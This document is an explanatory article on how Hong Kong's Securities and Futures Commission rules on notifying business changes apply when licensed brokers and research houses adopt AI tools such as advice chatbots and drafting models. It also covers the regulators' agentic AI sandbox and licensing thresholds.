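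The 2024 circular also appears to remain in place. In July 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told licensed firms to manage AI-related cyber risks in line with it and to comply with the notification requirements for high-risk uses. The guidance on agents was still only a plan on 2 November, according to *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (Srinivasan, 2026). Leung said the SFC would provide it as circumstances required, which does not commit the SFC to a date.

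The SFC intends to draw on the survey and on trials in the GenA.I. Sandbox++, where firms can test AI products in a controlled environment. Hong Kong's four financial regulators opened the sandbox to a wider range of firms in 2026, after an earlier version for banks, according to Linklaters' *Asia financial regulatory bulletin April 2026* (2026). *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (Cheng, 2026) reported in August that the first group has 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners with 36 use cases. Srinivasan (2026), in *SFC, HKMA launch first cohort of AI sandbox focused on agents*, interpreted the selection as a sign of a shift from experiments with generative AI towards tests of more autonomous systems.

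The use cases cover risk management, fraud prevention and customer experience. Fraud trials could show how well staff intervene when an agent raises an alarm, but they would give only indirect evidence about investment advice. A fraud team can often release a payment that an agent blocked by mistake, whereas a client who has sold at a loss on bad advice may not be able to undo the trade. To decide whether live advice needs a human reviewer, the SFC would need trials that compare how many wrong answers reach clients with and without a reviewer.

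## Notifying the SFC of significant business changes

Under the Information Rules, a firm that plans a high-risk use must tell the SFC about significant changes in its business and services. The circular also encourages firms to discuss such plans with the SFC as early as possible, Clifford Chance reports. Failing to give a required notice can be an offence, but skipping the early discussion is not.

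Some summaries confuse the duty to notify the SFC with early discussion. Loh (2024), in *SFC Regulation of Generative AI Language Models in Hong Kong Securities Markets*, writes that firms must notify the SFC of significant changes "especially during the development phase". Linklaters lists early discussion as part of the notification requirements. But the Rules don't require any discussion, and their deadline for notification falls after the change.

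### What the Rules require

The SFC made the *Securities and Futures (Licensing and Registration) (Information) Rules* (2002) under the Securities and Futures Ordinance, the main statute for Hong Kong's securities markets. The Rules set out who must notify the SFC and when; the version cited here is a late draft submitted to legislators in November 2002. The SFC's guidance page *Ongoing obligations*, last updated in May 2025, gives the same deadline and much the same trigger for notification.

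Licensed corporations and companies waiting for a licence must notify the SFC of significant changes in their business. Banks registered for securities business must notify both the SFC and the HKMA of such changes. Individual representatives must separately report significant changes in the types of services they provide for their firm.

Two notifiable changes matter most for AI. One is a significant change in the nature of the firm's business and the types of services it provides. The other is a significant change in its "business plan", which includes internal controls, organisational structure and contingency plans. When ten financial institutions asked what "business plan" meant, the SFC replied in its *Consultation Conclusions on the Draft Securities and Futures (Intermediary Information) Rules* (2002) that it wanted to know that a firm had proper structures, good internal systems and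 qualified staff, and did not intend to enquire into commercial strategy. Summaries of the AI circular mention only the item on business and services, but a model can change a firm's controls without changing its business or services.

Read literally, "nature of the business … and types of services" might require notification only when both change. The SFC probably doesn't read it that way, since the guidance page lists another item in the Rules, "capital and shareholding structure", as a change in share capital "or" shareholding structure.

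A firm must notify the SFC within seven business days after the change takes place. The Hong Kong Association of Banks asked for 14, but the SFC refused because it considered prompt notice important for protecting investors. But a firm must give at least seven business days' notice before it closes a business or moves office.

The draft also refers to services "to be provided", which makes it less certain when the seven days start. If a board approves an advice chatbot in March for launch in September, the firm's services "to be provided" have arguably already changed in March. The guidance page mentions only services "provided", which suggests that the SFC counts from the launch. A cautious firm could notify the SFC when it commits to the plan and confirm the details at launch.

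Firms must notify the SFC in writing and describe the change in full. They file the notice through WINGS-LIC, the SFC's online licensing system. The SFC's *Notice Specifying Licensing Forms to be Submitted under Part V* (2021) allows paper forms only when the system is out of service. If several companies in a group make the same change, one can notify the SFC for all of them, as long as the notice names them and they know about it.

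Breaking the notification requirements without a reasonable excuse is an offence under section 135 of the Ordinance. In its 2002 conclusions, the SFC did not give the size of the fine, but it promised to consider each case individually, including whether the firm knew about the change. A firm that repeatedly failed to notify the SFC could presumably also face questions about whether it was still fit to hold a licence.

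### When a firm needs approval

A firm that only has to notify the SFC does not need to wait for a reply. Other changes, including adding a regulated activity to a licence and modifying a licence condition, need the SFC's approval first. The SFC's *Licensing Handbook* (2020) lists fees of HK$4,740 for adding most activities and HK$2,000 for modifying a condition.

The handbook also gives an example of a change that needs notice but not approval. A firm that plans a website with stock quotes, account information and financial commentary should notify the SFC of the change to its business plan. If that website is significant enough to need notice, a chatbot that tells clients which funds to buy almost certainly is too.

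Whether a firm needs a wider licence depends on what the service does. The SFC's *Do you need a licence or registration?* says that software generally counts as advising on securities if it makes specific recommendations based on a user's age, risk aversion or expected cash flow. A tool that only filters public data transparently, such as one that lists shares below a chosen price-earnings ratio, does not count as advising.

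A stockbroker licensed to deal in securities can give advice without an advisory licence if the advice is "wholly incidental" to its dealing. The SFC considers whether the advice is subordinate to the dealing, whether clients pay a separate fee for it and whether advice is a major part of the business. A free chatbot for people who already trade with the broker might qualify. A HK$100-a-month chatbot subscription sold to people who trade elsewhere probably would not, and the broker would need approval before launching it.

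Licence conditions can also restrict business changes. The SFC may impose them on firms that test new technology in its Regulatory Sandbox, which is separate from the GenA.I. Sandbox++. If a condition limited a firm to 500 clients, for example, the firm would have to get the condition changed before opening the service to everyone, because notifying the SFC after the launch would not cure the breach.

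### Whether every high-risk use needs a notice

On a broad reading, a firm must notify the SFC of every high-risk use. Clifford Chance's summary could suggest this, because it describes firms that intend such uses as "subject to the notification requirements". A&O Shearman more carefully advises firms to "consider" their notification obligations if they adopt such uses. On the narrower reading, a firm must still assess whether its business, services or business plan has changed significantly.

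The wording supports the narrower reading. The circular refers firms to a duty in existing legislation, and a circular cannot add a new trigger to that legislation. The Rules do not mention AI or whether a use could harm clients. They require licence applicants to describe their technical resources and operational procedures, but these are not on the list of changes that firms must report within seven business days. A firm can therefore replace its technology without giving notice, unless the change also affects something on the list.

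The purpose of the Rules supports this reading. The SFC's *Securities and Futures (Licensing and Registration) (Information) Rules*, a December 2002 brief for legislators, states that the aim was to keep information up to date as "major changes" occurred, while limiting the burden on firms.

The best argument for the broad reading is that the SFC has already relied on this general wording to require notice of whole categories of service. In June 2018 it issued a circular applying the notification requirements to any licensed firm that intended to offer trading or asset management services in crypto-assets, according to Slaughter and May's *New regulatory approach for virtual assets*. The SFC's guidance page also requires notice of robo-advisory services, in which software gives investment advice. It refers firms to the SFC's *Circular to intermediaries on compliance with notification requirements*,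 which describes the duty in almost the same words as the AI circular.

However, crypto trading and robo-advice were new services for most firms that offered them, whereas a research report may be much the same product whether an analyst or a model writes the first draft. The precedent is good evidence that a firm should notify the SFC of a new AI advice service, but weaker evidence that it must do so whenever it uses a model to produce something it already sells.

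The meaning of "significant" is still unclear. The Rules set no threshold for revenue or number of clients, and don't specify whether a new channel for existing advice is a new type of service. A firm may also have to give notice of a use that isn't high-risk. For example, a broker that replaced its 40-person client service desk with a chatbot that answered only account questions would change its organisational structure considerably.

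### A broker that starts offering AI advice

A broker that has only ever carried out clients' orders may now want a chatbot to recommend funds to retail clients. It should first check whether its licence covers this. If the advice would be more than incidental to dealing, the broker has to apply to add advising on securities to its licence. It also needs two responsible officers for that activity, and finding them and getting them approved could take longer than building the chatbot. Responsible officers are senior staff whom the SFC has approved to supervise the business, and at least one of the two must be an executive director.

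The broker should talk to the SFC while the design is still easy to change. Linklaters places this discussion at the "business planning and development stage". The SFC's Fintech Contact Point welcomes discussions with firms planning to use AI, and firms with licensing questions can use its enquiry form. The most useful question to ask is probably whether every recommendation needs human review. The broker should keep a record of what it described and what the SFC replied. It should not treat an encouraging conversation as approval, and it still has to submit the notice.

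The broker then launches on a Monday. Under both readings, it must notify the SFC, because investment advice is a new type of service for this firm and is also hard to distinguish from robo-advice. The notice is due by Wednesday of the following week, counting only weekdays and assuming no public holiday. If the chatbot gives 400 investment answers each working day, clients could have received 3,200 by the end of that day. Early discussion is therefore the SFC's main chance to raise concerns before clients rely on the advice, unless the broker also needs a licence change.

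The Rules do not list what a full description of an AI service should include. A sensible notice would cover the launch date, the clients and products involved, the model and its supplier, and who reviews the output. If the broker starts with a pilot for 200 clients, it should probably count the notification period from the first day of the pilot, because those clients are already receiving the new service.

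The duty to notify is less clear for a broker whose staff already advise clients by phone, because the broker could argue that the chatbot only delivers the same type of service in a new way. That argument is risky given the SFC's treatment of robo-advice, and filing a notice takes little effort.

### A research house that starts drafting with a model

Suppose a research house has 12 licensed analysts who publish 30 company reports a month. They start using a model to write first drafts from company accounts and their own notes. An analyst checks, edits and signs each draft, and clients get the same reports as before.

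This is probably a high-risk use, because the model helps to produce investment research for clients. The house should adopt the high-risk safeguards, and the SFC encourages it, like the broker, to talk to the regulator early. The house needs no new licence, because it already holds one for the same activity.

On the broad reading, the house has seven business days from its first use of the model to give notice. On the narrower reading, it may not have to give notice, because its business is still investment research and it still provides the same set of reports. Before relying on the narrower reading, it should check whether its internal controls have changed significantly. Adding a model to the drafting stage might not count as a significant change if the same analysts remain responsible for the same work. If the house later cut its analysts from 12 to four, each would have to check three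 times as many reports, and the case for giving notice under the business-plan item would be much stronger.

The SFC could still learn of the change from the annual return. Under the 2002 draft, a firm's return must fully describe any unreported change, significant or not, in the information it gave under the licensing part of the Ordinance. If the house's licence application had stated that analysts draft every report, the return should probably mention the model. The return is due within a month after each anniversary of the licence, so a house that adopted the model just after one anniversary could take about 13 months to report it. The annual questionnaire also includes questions about generative AI.

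A firm that thinks a change is not significant would do well to record its reasons, the date and who made the decision. Or it could notify the SFC anyway, which would probably take less time than a lengthy legal analysis of whether it has to.

### What the SFC learns from a notice

Through a notice, the SFC learns that a firm has started something new, and it can then ask questions or inspect the firm. The notice doesn't show how well the new service works. The broker could file a perfect notice in the first week and find in the sixth month that 2% of its recommendations were wrong. That discovery would not by itself be a change in its business or services.

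Gradual expansion is also easy to miss. A chatbot might start with five funds, add eight a month and cover 197 after two years, without a significant change in any single month. The Rules concern changes in information that the SFC already has, which suggests comparing the chatbot with the firm's last description of it to the SFC, rather than with the previous month. A firm could set triggers for a new review in advance, such as a doubling in the number of clients or products.

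The chatbot could also become more autonomous. If it began by suggesting trades and later placed them itself, the change would be hard to call insignificant, and the firm might also need an asset management licence. Smaller steps, such as letting it prepare an order for the client to confirm, are harder to judge. The SFC could settle some of these cases in its planned guidance on agents.

A supplier can change the model without changing the firm's service. The firm may have to validate the new version, but the Rules would not normally require it to notify the SFC. One update could therefore affect 50 brokers on the same day without any of them notifying the SFC.

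The SFC's guidance page does not give the number of notices the SFC receives or any example of a language-model use that the SFC considered significant, so firms can't use the page to compare their own judgement with what others have reported.
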